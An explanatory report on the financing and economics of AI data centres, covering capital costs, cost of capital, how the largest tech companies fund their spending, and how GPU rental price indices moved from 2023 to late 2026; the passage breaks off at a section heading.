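# Compute prices, the cost of capital and the financing of AI data centres: how they affect the pace of AI development

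## What AI computing capacity costs and who pays for it

AI data centres are buildings full of specialised chips that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. The industry calls the computing capacity they provide "compute". The largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars each. Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for them with the cash their businesses generated. In 2026 their spending exceeded that cash, and they now sell bonds and shares and sign long leases to keep building. The growth of compute therefore depends partly on how much investors expect a data centre to earn, which depends on what its chips will rent for.

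### Owning, leasing and renting

AI computing capacity is usually sold by the GPU-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour. A customer who runs 1,000 chips for a day uses 24,000 GPU-hours. Some capacity is sold at hourly prices that cloud companies post on their websites. Large customers often negotiate private contracts instead, as the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). These customers typically commit to a minimum yearly spend and may get chips set aside for them, at prices outsiders don't always see.

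A customer who rents computing capacity by the hour can stop at any time, but the owner of the chips still has to repay its loan if prices fall or customers leave. A lease of several years moves much of that risk to the customer, who has to keep paying even if the same capacity gets cheaper elsewhere. A company that owns the chips and buildings it uses carries all of the risk, and keeps all of the gain if compute becomes scarce. Some leases cover only a building with a power connection, where the tenant installs its own chips, while others include the chips.

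### What a site costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates the cost of a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models, which draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs about $2.2 billion, or $11 million per megawatt. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion. Computing equipment costs another $5.6 billion, assuming that AI training hardware fills 70% of the capacity at $40 million per megawatt. The total is $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

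Scaled up to one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), that campus would cost $41 billion, which is close to other estimates. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front plus $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for hardware. Google's parent, Alphabet, divides its spending in similar proportions. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes the company as saying that servers and networking took about 65% of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026, and data centres the other 35%.

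To compare money spent once with money spent every year, Epoch AI converts the purchase price into a yearly charge, much as a mortgage converts the price of a house into equal payments. If investors require a yearly return *r* and the asset lasts *n* years, the standard formula for the charge on each dollar is:

*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on servers and networking costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the facility costs 13 cents. On that basis, a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. Servers make up about 60% of that, and running costs, including electricity, make up little more than a tenth. Nearly all the cost of compute therefore comes from buying equipment and buildings, and the owner has to recover that money whether or not the chips are in use.

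The yearly cost of computing capacity depends heavily on how long the equipment and buildings last. Alphabet assigns its servers useful lives of about six years and its data centres anything from seven to 40. A building or a substation can outlast several generations of chips. Chips can also lose their earning power well before they stop working, because newer ones do the same job for less. Van Nieuwerburgh compares loans against chips to aircraft leasing but finds the comparison imperfect because an airliner holds its value for far longer. Buildings can become outdated too, since racks that draw more power and need liquid cooling can make an older hall expensive to refit. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt site rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

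Van Nieuwerburgh's campus is equivalent to about 2,000 racks, or one per 100 kilowatts. A modern rack holds 72 GPUs, so one megawatt supports roughly 720. If those GPUs are rented out every hour of the year, each must earn about $1.35 an hour to cover Epoch AI's annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, which includes investors' return. The break-even price rises to $2.06 if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $1.11 if it lasts seven, and buyers have to commit the money before they know which will apply. Real break-even prices are higher, because no site rents out every hour and many racks draw more than 100 kilowatts.

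### The companies involved

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are among the biggest users of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic buy most of their compute from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind belongs to a company that owns data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing capacity cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

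Most of that compute comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle). They own some data centres and lease others. They use part of the capacity themselves and rent out the rest, except for Meta, which rents out little. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are newer, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. A fall in rental prices could put a neocloud with loans to repay out of business, but would do little harm to Amazon.

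Developers support both by putting up buildings, securing power and leasing the result to a tenant. Chip suppliers, above all Nvidia, design the processors, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. Banks lend to the companies and to individual projects. Private credit funds make loans directly, outside the public bond market, and insurers buy long-dated debt because their own obligations are long-dated. Public records show only part of who holds the debt. A November 2026 report by the US Federal Reserve, described in Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles held the riskier slices of developers' debt. The report also put the largest American banks' exposure to technology firms, developers, private credit vehicles and utilities at close to $1 trillion.

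OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and, in Van Nieuwerburgh's judgment, could not support large infrastructure loans on their own. When they buy capacity through a hyperscaler, they are in effect using its good credit rating as well as its chips.

The user, main owner and lenders of Meta's Hyperion campus are different parties. Meta originally owned all of the $30 billion project but sold 80% of the equity to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 through special purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold one deal's assets, contracts and debt. Meta is the sole tenant, and its commitments back the rent.

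### Debt, equity and the cost of capital

Debt is money that a borrower must repay with interest on fixed dates. Equity is money from owners, who get what is left after lenders are paid. Owners lose first when a project goes wrong, so they want a higher return. The interest rate on a loan is a reference rate, such as the yield on government bonds, plus a spread that pays the lender for risk. Bankers quote the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

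Spreads on American investment-grade bonds (those from borrowers with strong ratings) were low in late 2026, in the high 70s of basis points, according to Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*. Brill manages such bonds for the fund manager Invesco, which may hold debt of the companies concerned. Individual projects pay more to borrow. Hyperion's debt yielded 6.58%, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed in its own name for at least 100 basis points less, saving over $5 billion in interest over the life of the bond. By October 2026 some developers' investment-grade bonds yielded as much as 7.2%, as 董 reports in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, an article based on Bloomberg data.

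The cost of capital combines what lenders and owners require. The usual measure is the weighted average:

cost of capital = (*E*/*V*) × *r*ₑ + (*D*/*V*) × *r*ᵈ × (1 − *t*)

*E* is the equity, *D* is the debt and *V* is their sum. *r*ₑ is the return the owners require, *r*ᵈ is the interest rate on the debt, and *t* is the tax rate, which is included because companies can deduct interest from taxable profit.

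Suppose, using invented round numbers, that lenders supply 70% of the money for the $8.2 billion campus at 7%, owners want a 15% return, and the tax rate is 21%. The cost of capital is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 7% × 0.79, or about 8.4%. If lenders became nervous and supplied only half the money, at 8%, the cost of capital would rise to about 10.7%, and the project would have to earn nearly $190 million more a year. Most of the increase comes from the smaller loan, because more expensive equity has to replace the missing debt. The example overstates this somewhat, since owners take less risk when less debt has to be repaid before them, and they might accept less than 15%.

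By the mortgage-style formula, a rise from 8% to 11% increases the yearly charge by 8% on five-year chips, 23% on a 20-year building and around 10% on the campus as a whole. Customers who badly want compute would probably pay that, so the rise alone is unlikely to stop construction. Shortening the chips' life from five years to three raises the yearly charge much more, and a lender who offers too little money can stop a project outright. The size of loans is therefore worth watching at least as closely as their interest rate.

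### What the largest companies spend and where the money comes from

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, with analysts forecasting about $1.1 trillion for 2027.

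The money for this comes first from operating cash flow. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five hyperscalers (those four and Oracle) was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, and that on those trends spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter. Spending did exceed cash flow over the first nine months of 2026, when the five spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centres, and generated $542.9 billion from operations, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending.

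Operations thus still covered about 97% of the spending, but the share varied widely between companies. In the third quarter, Microsoft took in $58 billion from operations and spent $39.4 billion, while Amazon took in $42.4 billion and spent $77.3 billion (Moltzen, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, 2026). The five companies also paid shareholders $50.6 billion in dividends and buybacks over the nine months, even after cutting buybacks by 83%.

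They are raising far more than the gap. Brill lists about $99 billion of new bonds in 2026 from Amazon, $80 billion from Alphabet and $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle. Microsoft, which is not on the list, priced a $25 billion bond on 29 October, bringing the total for the five companies to roughly $250 billion. Alphabet raised another $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Much of this money is presumably for future bills, since Brill expects the hyperscalers' cash flow after capital spending to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029.

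Developers, neoclouds and special purpose vehicles borrow as well. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a separate market estimate of $599 billion. The two counts define AI debt differently, and the Federal Reserve's omits some private placements, so neither is complete. Seven large technology firms have also signed over $3 trillion of purchase commitments, guarantees and leases that have yet to start, none of which appear as debt. Adding that figure to the debt would be misleading, because it includes payments due many years from now at full face value and some guarantees that may never cost anything.

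In 2025 Morgan Stanley projected that hyperscalers' additional compute needs would require about $2.9 trillion of investment over 2025–2028, with more than half coming from outside capital. Van Nieuwerburgh breaks this down into about 60% equity and 40% debt, with the debt including some $800 billion of private credit and only $200 billion of corporate debt over the four years. The five hyperscalers exceeded that four-year corporate debt projection with their 2026 bonds alone, although some of the proceeds may pay for other things.

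The overall split also understates how heavily some assets are financed with debt. Hyperscalers tend to buy chips with their own money, while outside lenders finance buildings and power works, where debt often reaches 70% to 80% of the value. Lenders have so far mostly preferred longer-lasting assets. Loans against chips are newer and depend much more directly on rental prices.

### From rental prices to AI progress

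If compute is mostly a capital cost and outsiders supply a growing share of the capital, doubt about future rental prices could slow AI development. Nobody knows what a GPU-hour will rent for in three or five years. A lender who can't forecast the rent lends less, charges a wider spread, or asks for a guarantee from a company with stronger credit. Projects that can't find a guarantor shrink or wait. Compute then grows more slowly, and a larger share of it goes to companies with good credit, leaving other labs with less capacity to train and run their models.

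Any of these links could be weak. Long contracts may protect lenders from the price risk, or the hyperscalers may simply pay. Chips, electricity or finished buildings may also run short before money does. Microsoft trimmed its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

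## How GPU rental prices are measured and how they have moved since 2023

Rental prices for the same chip vary with the seller, the length of the rental and whether the seller can take the chip back early. Several firms publish averages, but each combines these prices in its own way, so a lender checking what a data centre's chips earn today will find several different figures. Most published prices cover four Nvidia chips: the H100, which went on sale in 2022; the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory; and the B200 and B300, which belong to a newer generation called Blackwell.

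### Why there is no single price

The most visible price is the on-demand rate, the hourly price on a cloud company's website. Providers seldom change this rate, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. When demand rises, the chips sell out first and the posted rate goes up later. A chart of one provider's posted rates is therefore flat for long stretches and then jumps.

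Some providers also sell interruptible capacity, which they can take back while the customer is using it. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, compiled for the research company AIMultiple, Sarı (2026) finds that posted rates for interruptible rentals of recent chips are about 46% lower than the same provider's on-demand rates. Cloud companies call this "spot" capacity, but this report uses "spot price" as traders do, to mean the going rate for any rental that starts now.

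Most GPU rental spending is under private contracts of six months or longer. Some providers also post rates for reserved chips, which give a rough idea of the discount for committing in advance. In early November 2026, the median posted rate for an H100 was $3.26 an hour reserved and $3.92 on demand. For a B300 it was $5.02 and $9.32. Those medians come from different groups of providers and mix contracts of different lengths, so a particular buyer might save much more or much less. Committing for longer doesn't always lower the price. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the on-demand rate to secure chips for later.

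Prices vary widely even within one category. Sarı found on-demand H200s listed from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. Many of the listed chips were also hard to get, so customers could not always rent at the low posted prices. Only 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings showed confirmed stock, with the rest sold out, waitlisted or of unknown status.

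Records of completed rentals avoid that problem because they show what customers paid. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the two approaches. On 16 October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate for that week was $3.53, 29% higher. The transaction index gives more weight to high-volume rentals and adjusts extreme values. The advertised figure is the median of 36 listings from 34 providers, so a tiny provider counts about as much as a large one.

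The two measures also cover different sellers and different periods, and EconoTimes cautions against comparing them directly. The gap still matters to anyone forecasting a data centre's income, because an owner who budgeted for $3.53 and collected $2.74 would earn 22% less than planned.

### How the main indices work

SemiAnalysis publishes two H100 indices that measure different things. The first covers one-year contracts. Every month the firm surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers, and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the results against transactions, including some that it arranges itself. The prices assume that the customer pays 25% up front. SemiAnalysis also quotes single prices, which match the middle of the range. In October 2025, for example, the range was $1.45 to $1.95 and the quoted price was $1.70.

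The second index, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, blends many kinds of rental into one hourly figure. The firm collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, online marketplaces and resellers, reduces them to one price per provider per hour, and averages these with more weight on hyperscalers. It rejects implausible jumps, and if a provider's price is missing, it reuses the last one for a limited time. For the H100, it also mixes in the contract survey. These rules keep the index steady when a provider joins or leaves, but make it slower to reflect sudden market changes.

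Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing capacity, bases its index on completed rentals, so the index reacts quickly. It has swung much more than either of SemiAnalysis's indices. Silicon Data, a start-up, publishes rental indices and a forward curve, which shows the on-demand prices that the market expects at future dates. Platts, S&P Global's commodity-pricing division, became the fourth supplier on 1 December 2026, when it launched 16 daily price assessments (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). They cover on-demand and interruptible rentals of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, priced both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge customers by the token.

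All of these firms sell something to the market they measure. SemiAnalysis sells detailed price data to investors and helps AI labs find chips to rent. In *how to price a gpu loan*, it tells lenders that there are very few well-constructed rental indices apart from its own. Ornn also sells price data. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) argues that older chips stay useful for longer than accountants assume, a conclusion that owners of older chips would welcome. Neoclouds that answer SemiAnalysis's survey also gain if customers believe rents are high. These interests don't show that any index is wrong, but they are a good reason to give more weight to a price move that appears in several indices.

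### The fall from 2023 to autumn 2025

SemiAnalysis has H100 prices going back to 2023, when the chip was new and scarce. Each column below is a separate measure, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
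| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, the composite fell by 57% and the midpoint of the one-year range fell by 43%. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to competition. Neoclouds had spare chips that the next generation would soon make less attractive, so they preferred renting them out at low rates to leaving them idle. The research firm TrendForce, summarising a 2025 Financial Times report, likewise found that smaller providers were lowering average rents while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had hardly changed their rates.

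Some individual prices fell much further than the averages. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported that one H100 cloud instance (a rentable server) was 88% cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024. The article came out in October 2025, when prices for one-year H100 contracts were at their low point.

### The rise of winter and spring 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, with most of the increase coming after January. Both ends of the survey range rose by about the same percentage, so a few expensive deals can't explain the change. Most people in the industry had expected H100 prices to keep falling, because Blackwell chips do the same work at a much lower cost.

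SemiAnalysis reports several causes. Companies were using more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented chips. Image and video generators needed a lot of computing power, and so did AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter. AI labs that had raised new money were also seeking chips.

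Supply tightened at the same time. Memory became several times more expensive, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or dropped planned clusters. AI labs renewed leases on older H100s and H200s, so few of those chips came back onto the market. SemiAnalysis found that by March customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

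The composite index barely moved over this period, slipping from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March, so it did not show the turn in the contract market. One reason is probably that it gives more weight to hyperscalers, whose posted rates change slowly. A price feed can also keep listing a sold-out chip at its old price.

TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* reports a smaller rise over the same months. It cites the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, whose sources thought the widely quoted 40% was too high and estimated that H100 rents had risen 20% to 30% since October. One of them, at a Chinese server company, described a steeper rise, from a typical 50,000–60,000 yuan to 80,000–90,000 yuan, but the later figure includes rack costs and the earlier one apparently doesn't. These sources described the Chinese market, while SemiAnalysis deals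 mainly with neoclouds and AI labs, so their estimates could both be right. Both accounts attribute the rise partly to expensive components and growing token use.

Blackwell rents rose much faster. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) put them at $4.08 an hour in mid-April, up 48% in 60 days, and attributed the rise to a shortage that was also causing outages at Anthropic and forcing OpenAI to cancel products. On Ornn's index, the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Tunguz also noted that every major model release since September 2025 had come just before or during a jump in B200 rents. The releases could have helped raise rents, since new models attract users and some need a Blackwell chip's extra memory, but labs were releasing models so often that many price jumps would have fallen near a release by chance.

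Measures of B200 rental prices differed widely that spring. SemiAnalysis's composite was $3.68 an hour in April, well below Ornn's late-April figure. SemiAnalysis also described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon.

### From the summer peak to the November peak

Ornn's B200 index reached $6.11 on 30 May and then fell back. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), relaying CNBC, reports that in late June traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted the index would beat that level again. But in July, according to the newsletter ARPU, Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of its most powerful Nvidia chips by 20%, citing supply and demand.

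By early September the B200's rental price had passed its May peak, and prices for older chips were rising too. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month on Ornn's index. Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or next-generation Rubin chips were apparently renting H100s instead. The rise was uneven, with the H100's price moving between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within 30 days.

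Rents on Ornn's index then climbed to new highs in October and November before falling back. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) carries a Cailian Press report with the peaks and declines. The B300's rent peaked first, in mid-October, and had fallen 24% to $10.87 by late November. The most recent B200 figure comes from *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026), published on 4 December. The table lists the reported values of Ornn's index in dollars per GPU-hour. The November peaks are calculated from the percentage declines.

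| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | – | – | 2.31 | Tunguz |
| Late April | – | – | 4.95 | Tunguz |
| 30 May | – | – | 6.11 | TechNews |
| 7 September | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 | 정 |
| 8 November (B200), 11 November (H200) | – | about 7.77 | about 9.95 | SpaceX资讯 |
| About 23 November | – | 6.53 | 9.07 | SpaceX资讯 |
| Early December | – | – | 8.92 | 中财网 |

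The November figures may be seven-day averages, as in the chart that accompanied them, so small differences between rows mean little. The overall rise is far too large for averaging to matter. Even after the autumn decline, a B200 rented for almost four times as much in early December as in early March.

Posted rates rose more slowly. Akash Network, which sells computing capacity, quotes the AIMultiple medians for August as $3.38 for an H100, $4.47 for an H200 and $6.22 for a B200. By early November, Sarı's figures were $3.92 (up 16%), $4.61 (up 3%) and $7.99 (up 28%). A small change in the set of providers could account for part of the difference.

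The H200 is the exception, because its median advertised price barely moved while its price on Ornn's index rose by about 70% between 7 September and 11 November. Completed H200 rentals therefore cost much more than the typical advertised rate, the reverse of the October gap for the H100. Advertised rates can evidently be below what renters pay as well as above it, and a shortage of available stock is a likely explanation for the H200 gap.

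EconoTimes gives another set of late-November prices, from an unnamed index, in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). On 28 November the H100 stood at $2.95, the H200 at $6.88, the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85. Only the B300 had fallen over the week. The H200 had risen 14.7%, so at least one index was recovering as the reports of falling rents reached the press.

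### The reported rent cuts of late November

Those reports concerned SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which became a major supplier of computing capacity in 2026. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the company had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. In the last week of November, news outlets reported that SpaceX had cut its rental prices for Blackwell GPUs and that Anthropic was returning 50,000 H200s.

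Both claims come from a note that SemiAnalysis sent to its institutional clients. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) and the Cailian Press report both cite the note, so they count as one source for the figures. According to the note, SpaceX lowered the rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, a cut of 20% to 35%.

Musk has since confirmed the direction of the change. In a post on 28 November, described in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he wrote that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer, but that tightly connected clusters, which suit large-model training, were getting more expensive and SpaceX's average rent was rising. He has an obvious interest in saying that rents are rising, and EconoTimes reports no prices to support the claim.

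The cut looks less dramatic next to other prices. It brought the price for small customers down to roughly what Anthropic and Google pay for large clusters, removing a premium that small customers had paid because chips were scarce. The new rate is also close to the $10.87 on Ornn's index for the B300. SpaceX rents out its machines mostly on short contracts and expects a large delivery of newer chips in 2027, so it has more reason than most owners to find customers quickly. SemiAnalysis did not conclude that the market had peaked. In its financial model, new Blackwell projects still earn a good return at an assumed price of about $12 an hour for the GB300, a system built around the B300.

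SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, which is different from returning the chips early. SpaceX is already offering the cluster to others from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour. That is 23% below the $6.53 on Ornn's index, but a price for 50,000 chips delivered months from now should be lower than a price for a few chips today.

Musk disputes that Anthropic is pulling back. He says the company told him it would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wanted much more capacity (IT之家, *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). Earlier in November, however, Anthropic executives had told financial analysts that the SpaceX lease would not run past the middle of 2027. Anthropic's payments are still rising, to $3.1 billion a month from December, but after early 2027 the agreement can be cancelled at 90 days' notice. At $5 an hour each,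 50,000 chips rented around the clock would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6% of Anthropic's monthly payment from December. Letting the H200s go would therefore be a small change for Anthropic compared with leaving SpaceX altogether in 2027.

Other reporting suggests that SpaceX was not alone. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published on 30 November, described a sudden surplus in the preceding weeks. Three days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who had seen AI start-ups quietly looking for someone to take over their capacity. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, suggests that new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could also free up capacity for American labs in the short term.

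Customers' spending gives another reason for doubt. On Ornn's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell by almost half, from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, finds the same pattern using Silicon Data's rental prices, and attributes the cheaper tokens to open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses used more tokens, but their spending still grew more slowly than before. At companies using the payments firm Ramp, token spending grew 42% in July but less than 2% in October. Growth recovered somewhat by mid-November, when spending was 12% higher than a month before.

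On 4 December, 中财网 reported that indices from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all pointed to broadly stable spot rents after a small, one-off dip that followed a change in regulation. Ornn's B200 rental price was still 40% higher than three months earlier, and at that price a cloud company could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. Few owners will recover it that quickly, because most capacity is rented under contracts signed when prices were lower.

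## Why future rental prices and the value of used chips are hard to predict

The rise in H100 rents in early 2026 surprised most of the industry, which had underestimated demand. Small errors in forecasting demand lead to large errors in forecasting rents, and to even larger ones when an owner or lender estimates what a chip will be worth in three years.

### Why small changes in demand move rents so much

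GPU time can't be stored, so the owner of a chip that stands idle tonight can't save those hours for next month's shortage. Carmen Li, the chief executive of Silicon Data, told Semafor that compute resembles oil and electricity partly because it is so hard to store or transport. Adding chips takes months, and owners have little reason to withdraw them when rents fall. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the cash cost of running an A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, at about $0.40 an hour for electricity and data-centre space, so an owner is better off renting the chip out at any price above that than leaving it idle.

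Economists describe these responses with elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the quantity on offer rises when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall. When customers want more (or less) at every price, the rent changes by roughly:

% change in rent = % change in demand / (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

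As an invented example, if the elasticity of supply over a few months is 0.1 and that of demand is 0.5, a 10% rise in demand raises rents by about 17%, and a 10% fall lowers them by about as much. Over a few years, suppliers can build more capacity. If that raised the elasticity of supply to 1.5, the same rise in demand would lift rents by only 5%.

When demand for chips grows, idle chips limit the rise in rental prices until they run out. In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, Ornn reports that customers were renting 74% of the A100s on offer on 1 March 2026 and 90% on 1 September, while the number on offer grew by 13%. The number of A100s in use therefore rose by about 37%, yet the spot price rose by only 20%. With 90% already rented, another increase in demand of that size would mostly raise the price. H100s were already hard to find that spring, and Semafor, citing Ornn's data,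 reported that their rent had risen 63% in a month.

A few customers are also large enough to affect rental prices on their own. If Anthropic lets its lease on 50,000 H200s lapse in early 2027, all of those chips will return to the rental market at the same time.

### How new chips lower the rents of old ones

Over several years the industry does add capacity, much of it from better chips. If a customer can rent a new chip for $6 an hour and it does three times the work of an old one, they have no reason to pay more than $2 an hour for the old one. Kshirsagar points out in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (late 2025) that a data centre with a fixed power supply may earn more by replacing old chips with ones that do several times the work per kilowatt. It might then remove old chips that still cover their own running costs.

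Ornn's figures give an idea of how far H100 rents could fall. At the rents of 1 September 2026, producing a million tokens with Llama-2-70B, an older open-weight model, cost $0.26 on a fully used H100 and $0.16 on a B200. The H100's rent would have had to fall by 38% to match the B200's cost per token. On gpt-oss-120b, a newer model that uses only a small part of its network for each token, the gap was 44%. Customers presumably paid the higher cost because they couldn't get enough B200s. On the newer model, the older A100 was unexpectedly cheaper than both, at $0.12. The tests behind that comparison used different software, so the ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that a cheap old chip can stay competitive on some work.

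Rents fall if the capacity to do AI work grows faster than the demand for it, and both are growing fast. Suppose demand at current prices doubles in a year while new chips raise capacity by 90%. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the price of the work rises by about 11%, and the rent of an existing chip rises with it. If demand grows by 80% instead, the price falls by about 10%. Three years of the first case leave rents 36% higher and three years of the second leave them 28% lower, yet few people could claim to know next year's growth in AI demand to within the 20 percentage points that separate the two cases.

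The A100 has the longest price history of any chip still widely rented. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and Zeoli found rents of $1.02 to $1.58 six years later, a decline of about 18% a year.

### Cheaper algorithms and the DeepSeek sell-off

Better software can also reduce the number of chips a task needs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, used about $5.6 million of GPU time, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which took nearly $600 billion off the company's value. Many investors had concluded that AI labs would need far fewer chips than they were ordering.

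The usual reply draws on William Stanley Jevons, an economist who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. Whether this happens with chips depends on whether the elasticity of demand for AI work is above one. Suppose a better algorithm halves both the computing each task needs and the price of the task. If the elasticity is 1.5, customers run 2.8 times as many tasks and need 41% more chip time. If it is 0.5, they run 1.4 times as many and need 29% less.

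H100 rents fell for about nine months after the sell-off, from about $3.60 to $2.84 on SemiAnalysis's composite, before contract prices began to rise. This is weak evidence for either side. Rents were already falling quickly before DeepSeek's release, so the release isn't needed to explain the later fall, and the rise had several other causes. The more extreme prediction behind the sell-off, a lasting collapse in demand for chips, has clearly been wrong so far.

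Token prices provide more direct evidence. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use of large models rose by 79% between October and November 2026, while the average price fell by 39% and spending rose by 8%. If lower prices caused the whole increase in use, the elasticity was about 1.2, just above the dividing line of 1. But use was already growing quickly, with spending up 40% the month before, so the true response to price was probably weaker.

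Whether a token price cut raises demand for chips also depends on why prices fell. If AI companies accept lower margins in a price war, each token still needs as much chip time as before, so demand for chips rises with use. If tokens get cheaper because they need less computing, demand for chips rises only if use grows enough to outweigh the saving. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, mostly because cheaper models arrive. If all of that fall came from using fewer chips, customers would have to more than triple their use every year to keep the same number of chips busy.

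### From future rents to the value of a chip

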